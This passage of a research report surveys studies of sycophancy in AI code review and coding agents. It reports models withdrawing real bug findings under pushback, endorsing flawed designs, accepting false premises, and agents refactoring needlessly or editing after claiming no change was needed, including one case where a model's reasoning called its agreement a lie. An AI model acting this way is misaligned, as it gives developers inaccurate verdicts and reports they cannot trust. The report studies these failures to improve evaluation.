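| Lenient reviewer, after the remark | 65% | 15% | 50 points |
| Confused reviewer, after the remark | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

Both reviewers now miss 15 more of every 100 defects. The lenient reviewer also raises 15 fewer false alarms per 100 correct changes, while the confused reviewer raises no fewer. If 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, the lenient reviewer misses 15 more defects but raises 135 fewer false alarms, a trade some teams would accept.

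Some leniency can be reasonable. If authors who say they have tested their code do submit fewer bugs, a reviewer should need stronger evidence before flagging their changes. An author's statement that a static analysis tool found no problems would also be relevant evidence if it were true. But an author can write that without running the tool, and a reviewer that is more lenient whenever an author sounds sure lets the author decide how strict the review will be.

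The code smell study shows that a single metric can mislead. Under the leading prompts, Qwen called every Feature Envy sample clean, which changed its verdict on 73% of them. It must therefore have flagged about 73% of the samples under neutral wording, although only about 18% had a smell. At least three in four of those flags were false alarms. The leading prompts raised Qwen's accuracy from at most 45% to about 82%, but its recall fell to zero. The table of precision and recall leaves out the neutral prompt, so readers can't work out how well Qwen told smelly samples from clean ones under that prompt.

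### Comments and names inside the code

An author can also make claims in the code itself. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to beginners' programming contest problems in five programming languages. They removed the existing comments, made changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, and asked models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each solution was correct.

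The comment "correct code" had a large effect. On Python, it cut Llama 3.1 70B's recall from 83.5% to 58.1%, but also cut its false-alarm rate from 51.0% to 16.7%. Comments presenting the author as an expert had small, mixed effects. Comments such as "I'm new to coding" usually made the models stricter. On JavaScript, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate rose from 32.8% to 51.6% and its recall from 72.9% to 82.2%.

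Moon and colleagues also replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, which usually made the models more lenient. Adding enough unused code had a similar effect. When the researchers added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall fell from 63.5% to 46.7%.

The paper reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect code, which is enough to calculate recall minus the false-alarm rate. The table shows this difference in percentage points, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

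| Model | Original code | "Correct code" comment | Random variable names | Comments misdescribing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.3 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.6 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 14.5 |

The "correct code" comment changed how readily Claude flagged programs, but not how well it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama distinguished them slightly better with the comment, because without it Llama had flagged about half of the correct programs. Misleading comments about the code's purpose made all four models worse at this, mostly by making them reject correct code. In a real review, a wrong comment is a fault that somebody should fix, but these models had to judge whether the program solved the stated problem.

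GPT-4o's five-point drop with the "correct code" comment is an artefact of the measure, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from recall. Its false-alarm rate was already low, at about 14%, so it had little room to fall as recall fell. The simple difference shrinks towards zero as a reviewer approaches flagging everything or nothing, even if its underlying ability stays the same. d′ (d-prime) allows for this by converting both rates to positions on a bell curve before subtracting. GPT-4o's d′ is about 1.4 with or without the "correct code" comment and about 1.0 with the misleading ones, so the misleading comments do reduce its underlying ability.

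When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before judging the Python programs, the cues changed its verdicts less, especially on incorrect code, where the average change fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points. But writing tests also made Gemini worse at judging the original code, with recall minus the false-alarm rate falling from 43.2 to 33.5 points. This was a larger drop than the "correct code" comment caused under the ordinary prompt, which still scored 39.9 with the comment in place.

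Other work suggests that such effects extend beyond one experiment. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard asked models to choose between a solution that passed its tests and one that failed, with a note attached to one of the two. On program repairs, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly 74% of the time without a note and 84% when a note described the right answer as a refined revision. When the wrong answer carried the note, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Averaged over both arrangements, accuracy barely changed (77% without the note, 76% with it), so the note mainly shifted the model's preference toward the solution that carried it. But Qwen chose a solution less often when it came with a note that 90% of developers preferred its style.

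*TREAT* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) tested how well 26 models, including GPT-5, could predict what programs would output. Changes that preserved the programs' behaviour, such as new variable names and misleading comments, reduced performance by 14.1% on average. Models show the same weakness in security review. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that they detect fewer real vulnerabilities when the prompt describes the code as secure.

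### What newer models do

The newest models in this line of research were tested outside software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. Each recommendation came with no account of how the assistant had chosen it, a short account, or a long one full of claimed checks. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the long account included a claim that the assistant had verified that requirement.

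The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however detailed the account of the claimed checks was. But long accounts made some models reject more of the good recommendations. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about, Qwen3-next-80B's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little. Across all five models, average d′, which measures how well a model tells good recommendations from bad ones, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The accounts therefore changed how readily the models rejected work more than how well they could judge it.

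This is reassuring about the Claude models, within limits. The instructions warned every model that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and the prompt always included the review that exposed the error. In a pull request, however, the evidence of a bug may be in a file that the reviewer never opens.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, some released as recently as autumn 2026, about everyday choices such as a cat's name. Many recent models resist an obvious request for agreement. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?" lowered Claude Fable 5's rate of agreement by 32 percentage points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models.

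A pull request description is closer to "I've settled on Luna" than to "right?", since the author has already made a choice and written it down. A team that tests its reviewer only with "looks good, right?" could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. However, the result for cat names may not apply to code, because neither name is wrong and a model that goes along with the user makes no error.

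Parikh also found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the neutral question. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", but by 17.0 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the leading version changed to match. The drop was 1.4 points when the question named both cats. Choosing "Is this change correct?" or "Should I merge this?" as the neutral prompt could make a similar difference, so two studies of code review could report different framing effects for the same model just because their neutral prompts differ.

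### Whether to hide the description

Removing descriptions from code changes would prevent them from distorting verdicts, but it would also remove the stated purpose of each change. Suppose a diff removes the code that retries a failed payment. This is probably a serious mistake if the description is "tidy up imports", but it may be the intended fix if the description is "stop charging customers twice".

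*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) argues that models' reviews stay superficial without the pull request description and the linked issue. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that human reviewers consider an AI-written pull request reviewable when it has a clear purpose, limited scope and concrete evidence that it works, and when a responsive person takes ownership of it.

It is harder to say how much a description improves a model's verdicts. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models 146 pairs of Java code samples, without commit messages. Each pair contained the code before and after refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the refactored version in 91.8% of pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. The researchers traced some of the models' disagreements with human reviewers to missing context,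 but they didn't compare verdicts with and without the author's stated intention, so the study can't show whether stating it would have helped. The refactored version also counted as the right answer in every pair, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

More background can also make a review worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as test signatures and how the code runs. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the author's description, but it is a reason to include less material with the diff.

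The easiest remedy is neutral wording. A developer in a chat can write "Review this function", leave out "I think it's fine", and state the purpose of the change separately. Models still raise false alarms under neutral wording, and the remedy doesn't help an automatic reviewer, which receives whatever description the author wrote.

Hiding the description altogether is more drastic. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the account of the work for models that prove susceptible to it. For code, removing the description would hide both the author's assurances and purpose. It would also leave the comments and variable names, which were enough to change verdicts in the experiments by Moon and colleagues.

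A better compromise is probably to keep statements of purpose and drop statements of quality. A reviewer can check "This makes the counter safe for several threads" but has to take "thoroughly tested and ready to merge" on trust. If the author has evidence, such as test results, the reviewer should see it directly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this approach for AI-written changes, arguing that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims made for a change.

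Another option is to have the model review the change twice. It first lists its findings from the diff and the surrounding code, then reads the description and checks whether the code does what the author intended. The description can lead to new findings, but the model should withdraw an earlier one only if something in the code or the requirements resolves it. This adds a step, and none of these experiments tested it. A team could try it on past changes with known defects by running its reviewer with the description, without it, and in two passes, then comparing recall and false-alarm rates.

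## Giving way in discussion of a finding or a design

A model reviewing a payment function reports that the code resends a request after a timeout, so some customers will pay twice. The author replies, "That's fine." The model apologises, withdraws the finding and approves the change, even though the bug is real and the author gave no reason to doubt it.

This model reached the right verdict and then gave it up, whereas a leading description can distort a model's first verdict. Withdrawing the finding would have been correct if the author had written "The payment provider rejects duplicates, see line 40" and line 40 had confirmed it. So whether a withdrawal is a mistake depends on what the author's reply contains and what the model can check.

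Most experiments on this problem used puzzles, trivia, exam questions or moral stories. They show fairly well when models give way, but their percentages don't measure how often a model reviewing code withdraws a correct report of a bug.

### Corrections and surrenders

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals. It calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a progressive flip, and the reverse a regressive flip. When a model reviews code, dropping a false alarm after an objection is a progressive flip, and dropping a real bug is a regressive one.

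SycEval put questions from mathematics and medicine to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases. The changes were progressive (from wrong to right) in 43.5% of cases and regressive (from right to wrong) in 14.7%, so about three in four changes were corrections. The tests used models from 2024 and included no code, so the figures are not estimates of how current models behave in code review, but the two terms are still useful.

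The terms classify a flip by its result, not its cause. If a reviewer drops a false alarm because the author sounded annoyed, the flip counts as progressive, even though the reviewer would drop a real bug for the same reason.

### What a flip rate hides

Many evaluations report only the share of answers that each model changed after the user objected. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) breaks this share down using about 760,000 short replayed conversations and eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the user's line, because models sometimes change their answers without any objection. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time, and an evaluation without the control would count those changes as caused by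 the user.

The study compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who challenged the answer without offering another. In a code review, this is roughly the difference between "I'm fairly confident this is correct" and "I'm not sure that's right." The table shows how many percentage points each user statement added to the flip rate on 240 moral stories, compared with the control.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly challenges the answer |
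|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, a model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other (average correlation of −0.01). A team that tests its reviewer only with "Are you sure?" could therefore pick a model that gives way when a developer states a view.

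When the models had to answer yes or no, the two rankings agreed more closely, but pressure also pushed the answers towards "no", whichever way the question was worded. If this carries over to code, a tool that asks its model "Is this still a bug?" after an objection would be biased towards dropping the finding. Asking "Is this code correct?" half the time would expose the bias.

Huang and Zhang also sampled each model's verdict on each story 21 times before applying any pressure. When those verdicts were split, an opposing opinion moved the model about 40 points more than when all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten stories where its verdicts were most divided and 17.5 points where they were unanimous. Claude Opus 5 didn't move in either case. An average over mostly easy cases will therefore understate how readily a model gives way on close calls, which are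 common in design.

The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so these results don't show whether the changes were mistakes. To test this, Huang and Zhang used a task much like tracing a loop by hand. Two counters change by fixed rules over several rounds, and the model is asked whether one of them ends above a threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly rechecked its answer when the user objected. It wrote out intermediate values in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70–91% under four of the six polite objections, and 85–94% of the replies with written work ended on the right answer. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without any visible work. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would make both look sycophantic,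 even though Sonnet's changes would improve a review and Haiku's would damage it.

Objections raised Sonnet 4.6's flip rate by only 4–6 points when the first answer in the transcript included a full and correct derivation, compared with 17–32 points when it gave just the value and the verdict. But a derivation with one planted error also protected the wrong answer from mild challenges. The protection didn't clearly reappear on new problems, so it is a weak basis for a rule. It does suggest that a reviewer that must explain how a bug happens may defend its finding better, whether or not the bug is real.

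### Giving in and not knowing

A model can also drop a correct finding because its grasp of the finding was weak from the start. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (*Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 2026) tried to distinguish this from giving in to the user. They put 200 questions to eight current models with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular wrong answer, or an opinion, three times. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model adopting it, excluding those where the model agreed from the start.

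| Type of question | Model adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common or clinical fact | 1.3% |
| Puzzle where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzle where 4 to 16 clues together refute the user | 29.7% |
| Exact value of an unknowable quantity | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The puzzles are logic grids of the "who owns the dog?" type. For each wrong answer, a program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. Models adopted 6.4% of the wrong answers that one clue could rule out and 48.0% of those that required combining 12 or 16 clues. The easy and hard questions came from the same puzzles with the same clues, so the difference comes from the question asked.

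The researchers checked whether each model could solve a puzzle by looking at its answers to the same puzzle in other conversations. Models gave up the right answer in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they reliably solved, and went along with the user in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 1 of 80 conversations about the puzzles it reliably solved and in 13 of 24 about those it could not. Most of the cases on these puzzles that a flip rate would count as sycophancy were ones in which the model had no answer of its own and followed a user who sounded sure.

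When two of the models repeated the test at maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's success on the hard puzzles rose from 24% to 98% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 70% to 100%. Neither adopted a wrong answer on any of the reasoning problems.

Code review produces findings of both kinds. If a function uses a value that may be missing, the model can defend the finding by quoting the line. A bug that appears only when two processes update the same record in a certain order may take six facts from four files to establish, so a code author who says "that can't happen" is much harder to refute. By analogy with the puzzles, a reviewer would be most likely to give way on bugs like this, which also tend to be hard for people to find later. A failing test lets the model check the disputed claim in one step. Agents that can run code have this option, but the models in this study worked without tools.

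The kind of pressure made little difference. The models gave way to plain repetition in 15.0% of conversations, to false arguments in 12.9% and to emotional appeals in 13.2%. Of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% appeared after the first push. But the user pushed only three times, so these results don't show what happens in a long argument.

### How far an objection should move a reviewer

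A reviewer that never changes its mind is no better, because authors often know things that the code doesn't show, and some of what a reviewer reports is false. A good reviewer lowers its confidence by the amount that Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of a bug, and the author, who is right about such things 70% of the time, objects. Take that to mean that the author objects to 70% of false alarms and to 30% of real bugs. The reviewer's odds of a bug start at 90 to 10, or 9. An objection is 0.3/0.7 times as likely if the bug is real as if it isn't, so the new odds are

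9 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 3.86

which is a probability of 3.86 / 4.86, or about 79%. The reviewer should be less sure, but should keep the finding open. Other replies deserve different amounts of movement:

| Author's reply | Chance of this reply if the bug is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief in the bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection, author right 70% of the time | 30% | 70% | 79% |
| Objection, author right 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 50% |
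| Objection, author disputes almost everything | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| A passing test aimed at the suspected bug | 5% | 95% | 32% |

An objection from an author who disputes almost everything provides almost no information. A well-chosen test provides more information than an expert's opinion, even if the expert is right nine times in ten.

Repeating "that's fine" adds no new evidence, so the reviewer's belief that the bug is real should stay at 79% when the author says it a second and third time. A reviewer that treated each repetition as an independent opinion would lower its belief to 62% and then 41%, and would dismiss a probable bug because the author was persistent.

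Whether a reviewer should withdraw a finding also depends on how sure it was at the start. A reviewer that was only 55% sure should fall to 34% after the first objection, and could then reasonably withdraw the finding. A rational reviewer would also show some of the extra movement that Huang and Zhang saw on close calls. A flip rate includes this reasonable withdrawal but not the fall from 90% to 79%, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

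*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models on multiple-choice exam questions with a false claim attached, and varied who made the claim. A credible source influenced the models much more than the user did. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right before, the models followed sources with better records more often. When the user and a trustworthy source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. Whether the model believed that the user or only a private grader would see the reply made little difference, which counts against the idea that models agree purely to please the reader.

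So the models move in a sensible direction, though perhaps not by a sensible amount. An unsupported claim from the user still moved them more than the same claim from a neutral third party. They were also easy to fool about evidence. When a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer, most of them moved nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. A model reviewing code could likewise give an author's statement "I ran the tests and they pass" nearly as much weight as the test results themselves.

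Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist good evidence, which matters most directly when choosing a reviewer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, averaged over right and wrong suggestions. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or credible sources. In small open models, removing the internal weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

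An instruction such as "don't back down when the author disagrees" may therefore make a model stand by its false alarms as well as its reports of real bugs. A test of such an instruction needs to include cases where the author is right and gives a good reason, as well as cases where the author is wrong.

Changing the form of the discussion may work better than trying to make the model less deferential. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) starts from the observation that models readily accept a user's counterargument in a later turn, yet judge well when they see both arguments at once. A review tool could give the finding, the objection and the code to a fresh session and ask which side the code supports, without saying which side a model wrote. It is unclear whether this would work on real pull requests.

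### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give way to a user who keeps pressing a false claim. A model played the user, who was confident and could not concede. It read each reply, chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns in total. A conversation counted as a collapse once the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice, without conditions.

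One set of 100 questions contained false presuppositions, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and another set contained stereotypes. The collapse rates below include the few cases in which a model was wrong from the start.

| Model | Wrong at the first turn | False presuppositions: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
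| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |

Excluding the questions that a model initially got wrong barely changes the results. GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave way the least of the four models, still abandoned about 64% of the facts it had first stated correctly.

These models mostly still had the correct information when they gave way. In the collapses over false presuppositions for which reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct fact 83% of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning at turn 12 described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

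That looks like the opposite of what Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found, but one study used hard puzzles that the models often couldn't solve, and the other used trivia that they usually could answer. More reasoning helps a model that can't yet check a claim, but it is less clear that it helps one that can already answer correctly and gives way after prolonged argument. Among the small Olmo models in SPINE, the version trained to reason collapsed on 88% of the false presuppositions and the ordinary version on 90%. On stereotypes, the reasoning version did worse (62% against 44%).

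The studies also disagree about emotional appeals. In SPINE, a model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals and 22% of plain objections, while in the scripted conversations adding emotion to repetition had no further effect. SPINE's simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening. The scripted comparison therefore better isolates the effect of wording, though SPINE is more informative about what a skilled and stubborn arguer can do. DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns was 20% with a fixed script and 50% with the adaptive user.

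Few developers will dispute one review comment 24 times. A long session with a coding agent is closer to SPINE, since a developer may return to the same decision repeatedly. Even there, real developers concede points and bring evidence, which SPINE's simulated user never did. Its collapse rates are best read as a warning that a model that holds its position after one or two objections may still give way by the twentieth.

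### Whether the problem has gone away

Queen and Zou tracked 50 findings on newer models. They classed as expired the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged, but the finding that a model's praise follows the user's stated preference had become stronger.

The two are compatible because they concern different behaviour. Developers can train a model to check whether an answer is right, but there is often no correct amount of praise. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reports the same split, with 1.3% of facts conceded and 77.0% of personal choices endorsed. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement with false claims have separate directions inside a model, so one can decrease while the other increases.

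The SPINE results fit the word "expired" less well. Short challenges on simple facts have mostly stopped working, which is probably what the trend reflects, but 24 tailored ones still succeed most of the time. Some models still give way easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers in the loop-tracing task after a single sentence. For code review, this suggests that a current leading model will usually stand by its report of a bug that it can demonstrate. Its opinion of a design that the developer obviously likes deserves more suspicion than it did two years ago.

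### Agreement with a design

A developer might write, "I've decided to split this into six services. Does that make sense?" Any costs of the split will appear over months, so the model has no known answer to maintain.

The closest general evidence comes from the personal choices in Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study. These were decisions about the user's own wellbeing, which differ greatly from software architecture, but here too there was nothing to verify and no trained rule against agreeing. Endorsement ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Maximum reasoning lowered it from 44.2% to 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 but left GPT-5.6 Luna at about 90%, although it had removed both models' concessions on puzzles.

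Endorsements could also change with the user's mood. When a user went from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 85% to 30% in one turn, although the choice under discussion stayed the same.

Bayes' rule can also show how much a model's approval should raise a developer's confidence in a design. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that a design is good, and the model approves 95% of good designs and 80% of bad ones. Approval should raise the developer's confidence to only 64%. If the model approves every design, its approval should not change the developer's confidence at all. A team can roughly estimate how informative the model's approval is by describing the same two designs twice and swapping which one the developer claims to prefer. If the model backs the preferred design both times, its approval provides no information about either design.

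*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE-SWE, a method for generating matched pairs of software engineering dilemmas. Both versions pose the same problem, but one contains a cue that tends to mislead people. In a pair about confirmation bias, the versions differ only in a mention of earlier success, such as a developer's comment that the team's last project used the same approach and went well.

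The hard part is making sure the cue is irrelevant. PROBE-SWE converts each dilemma into Prolog, a programming language based on facts and inference rules. The program shows every step from the facts to a decision, so the researchers can check the dilemma's logic and control the number of steps.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026), turns part of that method into a remedy. It draws out the background principles relevant to a dilemma so that the decision can be based on them instead of the cue. For the six services, that might mean stating when splitting a system is worth the extra work before looking at the developer's plan.

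PROBE-SWE is closer to design review than moral stories are, but it still differs in two ways. The logic behind each dilemma determines a correct choice, while real teams often disagree about which facts matter. Its matched pairs also measure how much a cue in one prompt sways a model, not whether the model would keep its objection after a developer had defended the plan for ten minutes. Measuring that would require past designs in which a particular choice is known to have caused trouble, and a developer who argues for that choice.

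### Questions built on a false premise

A developer can also ask for help with a design based on a false assumption. For example, they might ask, "Since our queue delivers every message exactly once, how should we remove the duplicate check?" Many queues don't guarantee exactly-once delivery. If the model explains how to remove the check without questioning the assumption, its instructions will introduce a bug if the queue can deliver a message twice.

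BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests an extreme version of this, in which the premise makes no sense. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with 13 techniques, according to Arena, which publishes rankings of models. According to Steel.dev's *Bullshit Benchmark* page, 40 of the questions are about software. A similar question, made up for this report, is how the colour of a database index should affect the length of a password.

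The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude models then began to challenge it more than 70% of the time, and later more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models lagged behind. The results cover models up to early 2026 and combine all five subjects, so they don't show how today's models would do on the software questions.

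Arena also found that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at spotting nonsense. A model that accepts the premise can use the extra time to build a more elaborate answer on it. Reasoning removed the concessions on logic puzzles because the prompt contained clues the model could check, whereas a nonsense question has no such clues. Arena concludes that developers can train models to spot nonsense, and that this ability doesn't simply come with larger models or longer reasoning.

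In the critique *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis argues that the scores mix the ability to spot nonsense with a habit of clearly refusing to engage. This concern is fair, because the most useful reply for a developer corrects the premise and then helps with the underlying problem, and that reply could score lower under a rule that favours flat refusals. Orbis also reports that a model's agreement with any top scorer correlates above 0.95 with its own score, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the top scorers challenge nearly every question, agreeing with them is almost the same as scoring well, so we would expect a high correlation whether or not style affects the scores.

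Plausible false premises are more common in design work than absurd ones. In SPINE's opening turns, the four commercial models corrected 92–98% of the false presuppositions, which is somewhat reassuring. But those presuppositions concerned general facts of the kind that appear often in training data. To find out whether a company's own queue delivers messages exactly once, a model has to check the configuration or ask.

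### Requests with something missing

Sometimes a developer's request is accurate but leaves out a decision. "Add caching to the product page", for example, leaves open how out of date the prices may be. An agent can ask, or it can pick a limit without asking. Picking one isn't clearly sycophancy, but it has a similar effect, because the developer gets compliance when a question would have been more useful.

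*Ambig-SWE* (2025) measures this with an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the SWE-bench problems. It separately tests whether a model notices missing information, asks a well-aimed question, and uses the answer. The models often couldn't tell a complete request from an incomplete one. When they interacted with the user over an incomplete request, they obtained important information and performed up to 74% better than without interaction. This appears to be a relative gain, so a model that solved 20% of the tasks alone, for example, would solve about 35% with interaction.

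The models date from early 2025 or before, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the 74% figure is unlikely to describe current agents. The study's design is still useful because it shows where the failure occurs. If a model uses answers well but doesn't notice when it needs them, a general instruction to "ask questions when unsure" won't help much, since the model isn't unsure. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains agents to ask better questions about underspecified software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on the user.

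A model may not notice what information a design leaves out, so a developer can ask for the gaps directly: "Before you judge this plan, list what you would need to know about load, cost and acceptable data loss." This gives the model something to do other than agree. It also makes some of the disagreement checkable, because nobody can test the claim "this will be too slow" without knowing how many requests per second the system has to handle.

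## Editing and adding code that the task does not need

A request such as "clean this up" sets no stopping point, and a developer could restructure almost any program once more. When the code is already good, a coding agent can report that, or it can make further changes that somebody then has to review and maintain.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested what agents do when they are repeatedly asked for more refactoring of programs that are already small and clean.

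### Ten requests to refactor

The 60 programs were all in Java. Fifty were standard solutions to textbook algorithm problems, each a single file of 13 to 229 lines. The other ten were highly graded student projects of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. For each program and tested model, another model played a developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in one session, for a total of 3,000 turns, but never named a file, a problem or a reason.

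The first-stop turn is the first turn in which the agent changes no lines, or turn 10 if the agent never stops. Six signals describe what happens before and after this turn. In the table, an "element" is a class, interface, enum or method.

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| S1, churn before the first stop | Lines added, deleted or edited up to the first stop, divided by the program's original length |
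| S2, churn after the first stop | The same ratio for all later turns |
| S3, edits despite a stop claim | Of the turns in which the agent says that no change is needed, the share that contain an edit |
| S4, rollback | Number of elements that the agent adds and later deletes |
| S5, reimplementation | Number of elements that disappear and later return |
| S6, recurrence | Average share of a turn's changed elements that had already changed in an earlier turn |

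Suppose an agent receives a 40-line file and changes 60, 30, 20 and 0 lines in its first four turns. The first stop is turn 4, and S1 is (60 + 30 + 20) / 40 = 2.75. If the agent then changes 10 lines in turn 5 and none after that, S2 is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

Agents left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 turns (15%). On the algorithm programs, the averages were:

| Model | First-stop turn | S1 | S3 | S4 |
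|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 24.3% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 4.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 16.0% | 13.0 |

Opus 4.8 stopped earliest but then resumed editing. Its changes after the first stop totalled 6.7 times the original length, compared with 1.4 times for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 times for GPT-5.5. Over the whole session, changes totalled about 16 times the original length for Opus and about 10 times for GPT-5.5, which hardly ever stopped. The turn at which an agent first stops is therefore a poor way to choose between agents on its own.

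The multiples are large partly because the files were short. On the student projects, S1 was only 0.47 to 0.88, but those programs were long enough that this still means roughly 650 to 1,800 changed lines.

Jiang and colleagues measured code quality after every turn with SonarQube, a static analysis tool, and a second tool that measures coupling (how much classes depend on one another). Complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt fell sharply after the first turn and then levelled off, while coupling kept rising. The first pass was therefore useful, at least by these measures. Because S1 includes that pass, it somewhat overstates the needless editing. The study didn't check whether the programs still worked after the refactoring, so even the early gains are real only if nothing broke.

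The programs also grew. On the algorithm problems, Opus added 42.1 elements per program and deleted 6.6, and GPT-5.4 added 47.9 and deleted 16.4. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 moved code out into a new method or class 22.6 times per program and merged one back in 0.1 times. Some edits cancelled each other out, as the S4 column shows, but S4 identifies a method by its name and signature, so it may count a renamed method as a deleted one. Full delete-and-restore loops (S5) were rare, averaging 1.32 per program for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 for the two Claude models. The GPT models also repeatedly edited the same places, with an S6 of 23–26%, while Opus spread its edits more widely (3.7%).

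Three smaller experiments varied the set-up:

- **Reasoning effort.** GPT-5.5 refactored a binary search program ten times at each of five effort levels. It made substantial edits at every level, and higher effort brought more rollback and reimplementation.
- **The request.** A simulated expert who gave concrete directions got more churn before the first stop than the vague novice did. With the bare prompt "refactor", agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognised that they were in a test.
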